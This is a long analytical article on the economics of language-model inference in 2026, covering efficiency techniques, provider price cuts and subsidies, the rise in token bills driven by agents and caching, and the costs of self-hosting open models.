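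Developers have learned to make small models do what only large ones could do before. They can train a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. They can also train it on far more text than its size would normally justify, which costs more once but saves money on every later call. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 3B, which matched its MMLU score three years later, has about 3 billion, so each token takes roughly a 58th of the arithmetic. Appenzeller found a 1,000-fold fall in price between the two, so all other causes together, including lower margins, account for about 17-fold.

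An August 2026 guide from OpenAI gives a more recent comparison, using BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% at a total cost of $33.27, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 84.0% for $1.33 at its launch price. The cost of a similar score therefore fell 25-fold in about three months. Luna's launch prices were a fifth of GPT-5.5's, so the other factor of five presumably came from using fewer tokens.

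A mixture-of-experts model does less arithmetic for each token because it uses only some of its parameters. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters to read a token, so it does a 69th of the arithmetic that a conventional model of the same size would. The real saving is smaller, because a conventional model could perform as well with fewer than 552 billion parameters.

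The unused parameters still take up memory. At one byte per parameter, V4.1-Flash would fill seven H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. Different customers' tokens also need different experts, so the provider needs a great many customers at once to spread the cost of fetching each expert. Gundlach and colleagues compared open models on GPQA Diamond and found that conventional models were still the cheapest at the lowest accuracy, while mixture-of-experts models became the cheapest as accuracy rose. They caution that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have been better for reasons other than their design.

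Lower-precision arithmetic stores each parameter in fewer bits. The 8-billion-parameter model from the first section takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, 8 at one byte and 4 at half a byte. At those sizes, an H100 working on a single answer could generate at most about 210, 420 and 840 tokens a second, respectively. Shrinking the model also frees memory for serving more customers. Lower precision also adds rounding error, which can make answers worse, especially at half a byte. Two hosts selling the same open model may store it at different precisions, so the cheaper one may give slightly different answers.

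Drafting, usually called speculative decoding, speeds up text generation. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which takes little longer than generating one token. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. If the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, a pass yields 3.4 tokens on average instead of one. The gain shrinks when the chip is busy serving many customers, because checking guesses needs spare arithmetic capacity. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that a better drafting model made token generation more than 15% more efficient. The full saving from drafting is larger, because that figure measures only the improvement over OpenAI's previous drafting model.

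Better batching keeps more of each server in use. Suppose a server handles four requests together, one needing an answer of 100 tokens and three needing 20 each. If it waits for the longest answer to finish before accepting new requests, it writes only 160 tokens in the time it could have written 400. Continuous batching fills each free place with a new request immediately, which in this example could raise output 2.5-fold. Providers with many servers can also choose where to send each request. OpenAI says this load balancing has cut its costs dramatically, but gives no figure. It also says that rewriting the low-level programs that run on its chips cut the total cost of serving by 20%.

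These savings can't simply be multiplied together, because some of them overlap. Drafting and batching, for example, both use the same idle arithmetic units. The savings also vary by job. The review job writes only 5 tokens for every 150 it reads, so it gains little from drafting and much more from a smaller model or lower precision.

### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices repeatedly in the second half of 2026. The table shows the main changes, with DeepSeek's for comparison. The dates and most of the OpenAI and Anthropic prices up to September come from Woolf. Where a new model replaced an old one, the row compares their prices.

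| Date | Model | Old input / output price | New input / output price | A million reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $180 → $36 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | $450 → $360 |
| 17 August | DeepSeek V4-Flash, off-peak | $0.14 / $0.28 | $0.22 / $0.66 | $22 → $36 |
| 17 August | DeepSeek V4-Flash, peak | $0.14 / $0.28 | $0.44 / $1.32 | $22 → $73 |
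| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 | $900 → $700 |
| September | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.22 / $0.66 | $0.15 / $0.60 | $36 → $25.50 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $36 → $17.50 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 | $700 → $350 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 | $875 → $700 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 | $1,750 → $1,400 |
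| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 | $1,750 → $1,400 |

The August prices for DeepSeek are conversions from yuan at the exchange rate implied by its own price lists.

The cost of sorting a million reviews on OpenAI's cheapest model fell from $180 to $17.50 in less than three months. The price of cached input, which matters more for coding agents, also fell. Anthropic cut it by 75% with Fable 5.1 on 1 September and by 60% with Opus 5.5, and OpenAI halved it with GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September.

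Both companies credit engineering for their lower prices. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI presents its July cuts as efficiency gains passed on to customers. Anthropic attributes the lower price of Opus 5.5 to the smaller amount of computing it needs. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the saving on typical work at 40%, twice the cut in input and output prices. Franzen (2026) explains in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the rest of the saving comes from the model finishing its tasks with fewer tokens. Cheaper cached input presumably also contributes.

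Engineering can't easily explain all of the July cut, though. OpenAI gives numbers for two gains, 20% from rewritten programs and 15% from drafting, which together would lower costs by about 30%, but Luna's price fell by 80%. Load balancing may account for some of the difference, but savings in the serving system should lower costs for the whole family of models, and OpenAI cut Terra's price by only 20% that day and left Sol's unchanged.

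Competition fits the pattern better. When OpenAI announced Luna in June, its input price was seven times that of DeepSeek V4-Flash, and its output price was 21 times as high. Woolf points out that Luna at its old price would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the chart OpenAI published with the cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheap Chinese models, and notes that the cut came three weeks after the launch. Serving costs are unlikely to have fallen by 80% in that time, so either the launch price was far above cost or the new price is below it.

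DeepSeek started a price war among Chinese developers that May with a permanent 75% discount, according to *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026), but in August it raised its prices and began charging double at busy times. Cached input on V4-Pro now costs six times as much as before off-peak and twelve times as much at peak hours, according to *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比”* (北京商报 [*Beijing Business Today*], 2026). *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (DIGITIMES, 2026) compares the scheme to electricity pricing, where higher prices at busy times move some demand to quieter ones.

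By late September, processing a million reviews cost less on OpenAI's small-tier model than on DeepSeek's own service at any time of day. An OpenAI spokesperson said the new prices were permanent (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*).

### Are investors paying part of the bill?

Many people suspect that AI companies sell tokens below cost to win customers, and that prices will rise when the investors covering the losses want their money back.

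The companies do lose money. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, unrelated to the cost of running models. Microsoft's accounts give an older, indirect measure of OpenAI's losses. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025.

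Anthropic's operating loss was small enough that charging 3.3% more for everything it sells would have covered it, if customers had still bought as much. The company had made an operating profit in the previous quarter, and it blamed the change mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing.

You can also tell very little about what a company earns on a token from its total loss. Suppose a provider sells tokens for $10 billion that cost it $5 billion to serve, and spends another $8 billion on research, training new models and salaries. It loses $3 billion, although customers pay twice what their tokens cost to produce. If it stopped selling tokens, it would lose $8 billion. Conversely, a profitable company could sell its cheapest model below cost to attract customers and make up the difference on its flagship.

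Defenders of the subsidy argument can reply that prices have to cover training as well as serving in the long run, because a provider that stopped developing new models would soon lose its customers to those that continued. That is a good reason to expect someone to pay more eventually, but the price of simple classification won't necessarily go up. A provider can recover the cost of training from the customers with the fewest alternatives, who are mostly buyers of frontier models.

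Better evidence on the cost of serving comes from companies that host open-weight models they did not develop. They have no training costs to recover and no flagship model whose profits could subsidize a cheap one. They compete on speed and reliability as well as price, but a host that charges less than its machines cost loses more money with every customer. At Relace's October prices for a version of V4.1-Flash, processing a million reviews cost $10.50, compared with $25.50 at DeepSeek's own off-peak rate. Gundlach and colleagues had already noticed in 2025 that developers of open models often charged considerably more than the cheapest independent hosts.

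If a company with no other source of profit can serve a capable model for $10.50 per million reviews, then a provider with far more customers and its own engineers can plausibly serve GPT-6 Luna for $17.50. The comparison would fail if Luna used many more parameters per token than V4.1-Flash.

Hosts' prices are also an imperfect measure of cost. Many hosts have investors of their own and may sell at a loss for a while. V4.1-Flash's low price on OpenRouter in late November lasted only days and may well have been a promotion. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out, and the researchers accepted, that many hosts set their prices for a fast service, which costs more to run than a slow one. This would make the true cost lower than the price. Hosts also rent many of their chips, so their costs depend on rental prices that can rise.

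None of this evidence covers frontier models. No independent company can host GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so outsiders can't check whether $8 and $40 cover the cost of serving them.

### What would make prices rise

Several things could raise prices, and some already have. The simplest is the end of a promotion, as with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, which Franzen lists at prices that will double on 1 January 2027. A provider can also withdraw an old, cheap model, leaving customers with a newer, more expensive one. Gundlach and colleagues found that when the price of an open model rose, it was usually because its cheapest hosts had stopped offering it.

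A shortage of computing capacity would affect more buyers. DeepSeek's peak rates and Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts suggest that providers were short of machines at times in 2026. Providers could also end up with too much capacity. Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If demand grows more slowly than the companies expect, they will still have to pay for machines that sit idle. Any price above the running cost would be better than leaving the machines unused, so overbuilding could lower prices even while it ruins some of the companies.

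Weaker competition would matter most at the frontier, where only a few companies sell comparable models. For now buyers have the advantage. The chief economist of Ramp, a corporate spending platform, said that AI companies were having to cut prices while customers moved to simpler models (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*).

Even if prices don't rise, they will probably fall more slowly once margins are thin. Gundlach and colleagues pointed out in their LessWrong post that competition can lower prices only until they reach cost. After that, only better algorithms and hardware would lower them further. At the 4.6-fold yearly rate for open models on GPQA Diamond, the $17.50 bill for a million reviews would fall to $3.80 after a year. At the 1.7-fold rate for the least capable models, it would fall to about $10.

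A price rise would do little harm to a shop that sorts reviews. DeepSeek's August increase more than tripled the cost of the job at peak hours, and a tripling of Luna's price would bring the cost of sorting a million reviews to $52.50. The shop could also switch to an open-weight model. Other companies have already downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, and can host them even if DeepSeek raises its own prices or stops releasing new models. As long as several companies compete to host those copies, no provider can charge much more than the hosts' costs for work that the models do well enough.

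## Why do bills rise while token prices fall?

A bill is the average price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, so it grows when use rises faster than the price falls. Use rose very fast in 2025. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*, based on data from its corporate spending platform, reports that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. Uber then used up its 2026 AI budget in four months.

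### What buyers pay per token

A price list shows what each model costs but not which models people buy. Several companies therefore publish an effective price, which is the money spent divided by the tokens used. The effective price falls when providers cut prices, buyers switch to cheaper models, or more of their tokens are cached input.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the effective price of tokens, based on business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, fell 41%, from $1.15 per million in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September. By October, Ramp put the peak at $1.22, in late February, and the fall at 48%, according to Phillips's *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026). Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, which covers a wider market that includes open-weight models, fell 69%, from a peak of $2.07 in late May to $0.65 on 21 November.

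Most of this price drop came after the spring. YipitData, which tracks large companies' purchases through cloud providers and traffic on OpenRouter, found that effective prices fell only 6% between January and the end of May.

Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, also runs a gateway that passes its customers' calls on to model providers. Its data is the most useful here because it covers both tokens and spending. Each figure in the table is the change from the month before. The figures come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) for May, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) for June and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) for July.

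| 2026 | Tokens | Spending | Average price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | +20% | +43% | almost +20% |
| June | +29% | +27% | flat |
| July | +59% | +37% | −13.6% |

Over the three months, tokens and spending both grew about 2.5-fold, and the average price returned to its April level. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price then fell 23.2% in August. A later Vercel chart that Woolf reproduces shows the average price at 43.3% of its April level, with total spending still rising. Vercel values every request at list price, so its customers may have paid less than these figures imply.

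On Ramp's platform, falling prices nearly offset growing use. Token use rose in August and September while spending on tokens stayed flat. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total AI spending then grew by 1.65% in October, to a new peak. The growth in bills is also very uneven across firms. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The median firm in that group spends about $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median across all firms is $16.32.

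### More tokens for each answer

Reasoning tokens can raise the cost of an answer even when every listed price falls. In the earlier example, 500 reasoning tokens made a one-word review label about 15 times as expensive. That increase would cancel a little more than a year of price falls at Roodman's average rate of 13-fold a year.

It is hard to say how much of the growth in bills comes from reasoning alone. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and customers on the gateway used about twelve times as many tokens per request with it as with K2.5, an earlier model. The price per token would have to fall by 92% for a request that size to cost the same as before. But Vercel attributes the heavy use to agent work, so many of those tokens were probably old conversation resent by the agent. Zhu's attempt to measure the price of a completed task was inconclusive.

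### A 20-step agent task

At each step of an agent's work, the model reads the conversation so far and writes a command, then software runs the command and adds the result to the conversation. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the software has to send the whole conversation every time. By April 2026, agents accounted for 59% of the tokens passing through Vercel's gateway, twice their share six months earlier.

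Suppose an agent fixing a bug starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code. At each step the model writes 500 tokens, including its reasoning, and the result of its command adds 1,500 more. The model rereads the whole conversation at every step, so it reads 20,000 tokens at the first step, 22,000 at the second and 58,000 at the twentieth and last. The total is 20 × (20,000 + 58,000) / 2 = 780,000 tokens of input, although the conversation is only 60,000 tokens long when it ends.

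Only 58,000 of those input tokens are new to the provider, and the rest can come from the cache. At the list prices of GPT-6.2 Sol, the task costs about 29 cents:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 58,000 | $2.00 | $0.116 |
| Cached input | 722,000 | $0.10 | $0.072 |
| Output | 10,000 | $10.00 | $0.100 |
| Total | 790,000 | | $0.288 |

Without caching it would cost $1.66. A storage charge at Anthropic's five-minute rate would add about three cents to the cached version.

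Cached input makes up 91% of the tokens here but only a quarter of the cost. It comes to dominate the cost as the task gets longer, because new input and output grow in proportion to the number of steps, while cached input grows roughly with the square of that number. The next table shows cached input's share of the total cost for tasks of 20 and 100 steps, at the current cached rate and at the $0.20 that OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Sol in September.

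| Steps | Share of tokens | Share of cost at $0.10 | Share of cost at $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | 25% | 40% |
| 100 | 98% | 56% | 71% |

Woolf's estimate that cached input makes up 96% to 99% of token spending on coding agents is much closer to its share of tokens than to its share of dollars. Woolf also estimates that Anthropic's 75% cut to the cached rate on Fable lowered the cost of using the model by 70% to 75%. In this example, the cut from $1.00 to $0.25 lowers the cost of the 100-step task by 54% and that of the 20-step task by 30%. Only an agent with a very long history that adds little at each step would save as much as Woolf suggests.

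The example also shows why an effective price can mislead. The 20-step task costs 36 cents per million tokens, while sorting reviews on the same model costs $2.26 per million because almost none of the review input is cached. If a company moves from sorting reviews to running agents, its average price per token falls by more than 80% even if no provider changes its prices, but each 20-step task costs as much as sorting 820 reviews.

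Real purchases show the same effect. Businesses on Ramp paid an average of $1.42 per million tokens for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, although its list price was $5 for input and $30 for output. At list prices, including $0.50 for cached input, at least 80% of the tokens would have to be cached to bring the average that low. Volume discounts may explain part of the gap. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, told Phillips that cached input from longer agent sessions was one reason average prices fell during 2026. Some of Ramp's 41% fall therefore probably comes from a change in the kind of work, which saves nothing for a customer who makes short calls.

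These agents mostly don't run unattended. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. Employees seem to start and supervise most of the work during office hours. Agents still reread their history just as often when someone supervises them, though.

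### Moving to more expensive models

In the first half of 2026, many buyers moved to models that cost more. On Vercel's gateway, the average price per token rose by almost 20% in May, even though the share of tokens going to DeepSeek's cheap models jumped from under 1% to 17%. DeepSeek took only about 1% of spending, so the average price of all other tokens must have risen by about 40% that month.

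Silicon Data's index points the same way. It measures the average price of a million tokens, weighted by use, although its name includes the word "expenditure". In June, Fortune (2026) cited it as evidence that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. If the index doubled, though, buyers were paying twice as much for the average token. Zhu's quality-adjusted index of list prices changed little between January and July 2026, so the most likely cause is a shift towards more expensive models.

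By late summer, the shift toward frontier models had partly reversed. Their share of tokens on Ramp fell from 53% in early August to 45% a month later, and some companies told Ramp that they had set cheaper models as the default for their staff. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 56% in August. Price had already limited demand for Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model on sale. In its first month back on the market, it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

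These averages combine buyers whose cost per token fell with buyers whose cost rose. In July, a quarter of the larger teams on Vercel's gateway cut their cost per token by more than 30%, while another quarter paid at least 20% more. Most of the teams whose costs fell had been paying more than average, and most of those whose costs rose had been paying less. Frontier models still account for most of the spending, with a 69.5% share on Ramp in October, up slightly from September.

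### New uses

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after the steam engine became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, told Fortune that AI spending is an example of this "Jevons paradox".

Bills rise while token prices fall only if growth in use more than offsets the lower price. After a 41% fall in price, a buyer must use 69% more tokens to spend the same amount. In Vercel's July figures, the price fell by 13.6%, which 16% more tokens would have offset, and use grew by 59%. In Ramp's figures for August and September, use did not grow enough to raise spending.

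Even where spending rises, the lower price may not be the reason. Token use on Vercel's gateway also grew by 20% in May, when the average price was rising. In July, the extra use itself lowered the average price, which Vercel calculates would have stayed flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. The average OpenAI token cost 42% less than in June because 85% of the volume OpenAI gained went to GPT-5 nano, the cheapest model in the GPT-5 family. Those customers may well have added work that was worth doing only with a very cheap model, but that model's price had not recently fallen.

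Better models also attract new work at high prices. Kimi K3 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Yet use of Moonshot's other models fell only slightly, so nearly all of K3's traffic was additional. Woolf thinks total spending has risen because models are improving faster than they are getting cheaper.

Customer service is the clearest new use in the data. Kharazian found that support departments' share of the AI spending Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because of chatbots. Engineering teams still accounted for 72%. Kharazian expects customer service to rely on cheaper, faster models, so it may increase token use much more than spending.

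### Does capability bought with more computing stay expensive?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in October 2025 that AI progress increasingly depended on spending that recurs with every use. Developers improve reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Ord found that most of the benefit came from teaching models to make good use of much longer reasoning. In one early example, the reasoning was about 30 times as long. Raising a model's score on a competition mathematics test from 20% to 80% typically took 100 times as much computing per answer. Getting the same gain from more reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

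Reinforcement learning had been good value while it was a tiny part of the cost of training, but Ord thought that stage was nearly over and that further gains would then have to come mostly from longer reasoning. A developer can spread the cost of training over more customers, but each answer needs its own computing, so more customers don't lower the cost per answer in the same way.

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied that the cost of any fixed capability soon falls. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year for new levels of performance. If an answer needs 100 times as much computing when a capability is new, that extra cost would disappear in about 13 months at this rate. It would take about 22 months at their average rate of 13-fold a year, and three years at the 4.7-fold rate for two-year-old levels. These rates already include reasoning tokens.

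Denain is right about a buyer whose needs stay the same. Later models can reach the same score with fewer parameters and shorter reasoning, so the extra computing that Ord treats as a lasting requirement of a capability can shrink. The cost of reaching a fixed GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of 725, which supports Denain's reply.

Ord is right about a buyer who always wants the best model. That buyer moves to the next expensive capability before the last one gets cheap. Gundlach and colleagues found that running frontier models on benchmarks costs 3 to 18 times more each year. The two claims are compatible, and the heaviest spenders on Ramp probably resemble Ord's buyer more closely.

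### What reaches a labelling job

A shop that sorts reviews with short, separate calls and reasoning turned off avoids most of these causes. It can stay with a cheap model when a better one comes out. It may choose to use more tokens as they get cheaper, but it can reverse that choice. For example, asking ten questions about each review in ten separate calls would cost $175 per million reviews on GPT-6 Luna, instead of $17.50 for one question.

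There is no growing history either, as long as each review is a separate call. If the shop instead labelled 1,000 reviews in one running conversation, with each adding 155 tokens, the model would reread about 77 million tokens. Even if all the rereading were charged at Luna's cached rate, the labels would cost about 79 cents instead of less than two cents.

Reasoning is the cause most likely to raise the shop's bill by accident, because some models reason unless the customer turns it off. If the shop overlooks that setting and the model uses 500 reasoning tokens per review, the job costs slightly more on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, even at off-peak prices, than it did on GPT-3.5 Turbo more than three years earlier, in March 2023.

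## When is it cheaper to run an open model yourself?

You can use an open-weight model by paying a host for each token or by running the model on a machine you rent or own. A machine costs money even when it is idle, so the cost per token of running the model yourself depends mostly on how much work you have for the machine.

Processing the million reviews costs $17.50 with GPT-6 Luna, a closed model, and $10.50 with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at Relace's October rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an older open model released in August 2025, is cheaper still. In May 2026, the price-comparison site AI Model Matrix listed it at $0.039 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens. At those rates, processing the reviews costs $6.75 if the model doesn't use tokens for reasoning.

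A buyer who finds an open model good enough can get most of the saving over a closed model by paying a host to run it, without running any hardware. Many arguments for self-hosting compare its cost only with the price of a closed model, when they should compare it with the host's price. Hosts also compete hard. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, counts 18 to 22 providers on OpenRouter for several popular open models. The most expensive provider of a model charged 1.8 to 5.6 times as much for output as the cheapest.

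### Hourly cost, speed and utilisation

The cost of running a model yourself follows from three numbers:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation)

Suppose a GPU (the type of chip that runs most language models) costs $2 an hour and can produce 2,000 tokens a second. If it is always busy, it produces 7.2 million tokens an hour, at $0.28 per million. If it is busy only 20% of the time, it produces 1.44 million tokens for the same $2, and the cost rises to $1.39 per million.

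| Utilisation | Tokens per hour | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.2 million | $0.28 |
| 75% | 5.4 million | $0.37 |
| 24% | 1.7 million | $1.16 |
| 20% | 1.4 million | $1.39 |
| 5% | 0.36 million | $5.56 |

The 24% row represents a machine that runs at full capacity for 40 hours a week and sits idle on nights and weekends. Few machines that serve office staff are used even that much, because the owner has to buy enough capacity for the busiest hour. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) cites published utilization figures of 15% to 22% for internal developer tools, and adds that even well-run systems rarely exceed 25% to 35%.

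A host can keep its machines busier by combining customers whose busy hours differ. At 75% utilisation, the host's cost in this example is $0.37 per million tokens, about a quarter of the cost at 20%. It could charge twice its cost and still be much cheaper per token than a typical office running its own machine.

When a machine is rented by the hour, only the paid hours count towards utilisation. A renter can therefore raise utilisation by switching the machine off at night, without processing more texts.

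### What a GPU costs to rent

Rents vary by chip, supplier and contract. In October 2026, the cloud company Massed Compute listed an A100, a chip from 2020, at $1.35 to $1.38 an hour and an H100 at $2.73 (Mills, 2026, *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*). That month, an index of prices paid for H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, but the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, 2026, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*). A calculation that uses advertised prices may therefore overstate the rent by more than a quarter.

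Newer chips cost far more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives these prices for 28 November:

| Chip | Rent per hour | Change in a week |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | +2.1% |
| H200 | $6.88 | +14.7% |
| B200 | $9.52 | +4.7% |
| B300 | $10.85 | −5.7% |

Massed Compute listed one version of the H200 at $3.62 in October, so it pays to ask several suppliers.

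H100 rents fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, and have changed little since. But Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median advertised price for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of the increase may come from expensive new chips joining the newer group.

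Memory prices also rose in 2026, which affects anyone buying hardware. IntuitionLabs reports that fast memory now accounts for 30% to 40% of the cost of building an AI chip, up from under 20% two generations earlier. At that share, a 50% rise in memory prices adds 15% to 20% to the cost of building the chip.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) shows that token prices fell over the same year that chip rents rose. Both changes make self-hosting on recent chips less attractive. The rise in rents may not last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in late November, and brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on to others servers they had rented and no longer needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*).

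### How many tokens a chip can produce

Ornn used published speed measurements and rents from 1 September 2026 to calculate the cost of running two models. One is gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, and the other is Llama 2 70B, an older model that uses all of its 70 billion. The table gives the cost per million output tokens, for the chips alone. "Full use" assumes a queue of work that never runs out, and the base case is closer to serving live requests.

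| Chip | gpt-oss-120b, full use | gpt-oss-120b, base case | Llama 2 70B, full use | Llama 2 70B, base case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.12 | $0.29 | $0.28 | $0.75 |
| H100 | $0.27 | $0.64 | $0.26 | $0.68 |
| H200 | $0.35 | $0.98 | $0.32 | $0.81 |
| B200 | $0.15 | $0.47 | $0.16 | $0.39 |

Surprisingly, the A100 runs gpt-oss-120b for less than half the cost of the newer H100. The A100 rents for half as much and reads its memory about 60% as fast, which would make it only about 20% cheaper at writing tokens. The measurements of the two chips come from different serving setups, which may explain much of the remaining difference. Ornn also sells data on GPU prices, including forecasts of what older chips will rent for, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

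Even with these favourable figures, it is hard to run the model for less than a host charges. For a job that reads as many tokens as it writes, the May price of gpt-oss-120b comes to about $0.22 per million output tokens. The A100 and B200 cost less than that at full use, but no chip does in the base case.

Other measurements of speed differ widely. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) measured a single GPU at roughly 157 tokens a second while busy, or about 288 million a month at 70% utilisation. The GPU would have to produce 3.7 billion tokens a month to match a host charging $0.60 per million, and 14.9 billion to match one charging $0.15. Those figures imply a rent of about $2,230 a month, so at the measured speed the GPU's tokens cost nearly $8 per million.

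At the other extreme, SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* gives 44,489 tokens a second for one B200, at $0.011 per million tokens. In the test, the model reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, and the speed appears to include both. The price implies the chip costs $1.76 an hour. At the late-November rent of $9.52 an hour, the same speed gives about $0.06 per million, which is still very cheap. A buyer therefore needs a speed measured on work like their own, with a similar mix of reading and writing and as many requests at once.

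### Sixty-four coding tasks

In July 2026, aistack, run by the Belgian chip research centre imec, gave the same 64 coding tasks to several open models and to Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows the total cost of all 64 tasks. The ownership costs spread the purchase price over five years and leave out power and maintenance.

| Model and hardware | Tasks solved | Paid by the token | Rented | Owned, always busy | Owned, 30% busy |
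|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, one H200 | 37% | $57.67 | $1.62 | $0.43 | $1.43 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, four H200s | 42% | $2.13 | $7.19 | $1.90 | $6.33 |
| GLM-5.2, eight B200s | 63% | $92 | $71.23 | $13.84 | $46.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.5% | $98 | – | – | – |

The four H200s would have to be busy 89% of the time, day and night, for five years to beat DeepSeek's own price. The eight B200s would have to be busy only 15% of the time to beat GLM-5.2's per-token price. aistack concludes that saving money is probably not a good reason to buy GPUs.

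Much of the difference between models comes from how providers price cached input. DeepSeek charges very little for it, and it makes up most of what a coding agent reads. Renting looks 35 times cheaper for Qwen largely because the Qwen price comes from Alibaba, which offered no cache discount on that model.

The result for GLM-5.2 is also less favourable than it looks from the 15% figure, because aistack used the number of simultaneous sessions that had the lowest hardware cost per task for each system, even if developers would find it slow. With eight simultaneous sessions, GLM-5.2 already took three times as long as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

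Self-hosting has since become less competitive on price. The rental costs in the table imply about $5.29 an hour for a B200 in July. At the more recent price of $9.52, renting the eight chips for the same 101 minutes would cost $128, more than Opus 4.8 did. Opus 5.5 also came with price cuts of 20% to 60%, depending on the type of token, which would reduce the cost of the same tokens to roughly $39 to $78. To match that, an owned server would have to be busy 18% to 35% of the time, not counting the cost of power and staff.

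### How long hardware takes to pay for itself

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, calculated payback times for nine open models against the closed models of September 2025. Their rule is:

months to pay back = hardware price / (monthly bill by the token − monthly electricity)

For gpt-oss-120b, the paper assumes two A100s at $15,000 each, together producing 220 tokens a second. They run during office hours, which the paper gives as 160 hours a month, although its token totals imply 176. At 176 hours, they produce 139 million tokens a month. The paper assumes that two thirds of these are output, so the same number of tokens from GPT-5 would cost $987 a month, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Electricity costs about $21 a month, so the hardware pays for itself in 31 months.

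A small model that fits on a $2,000 graphics card paid for itself within about three months, while the largest models took up to 69 months.

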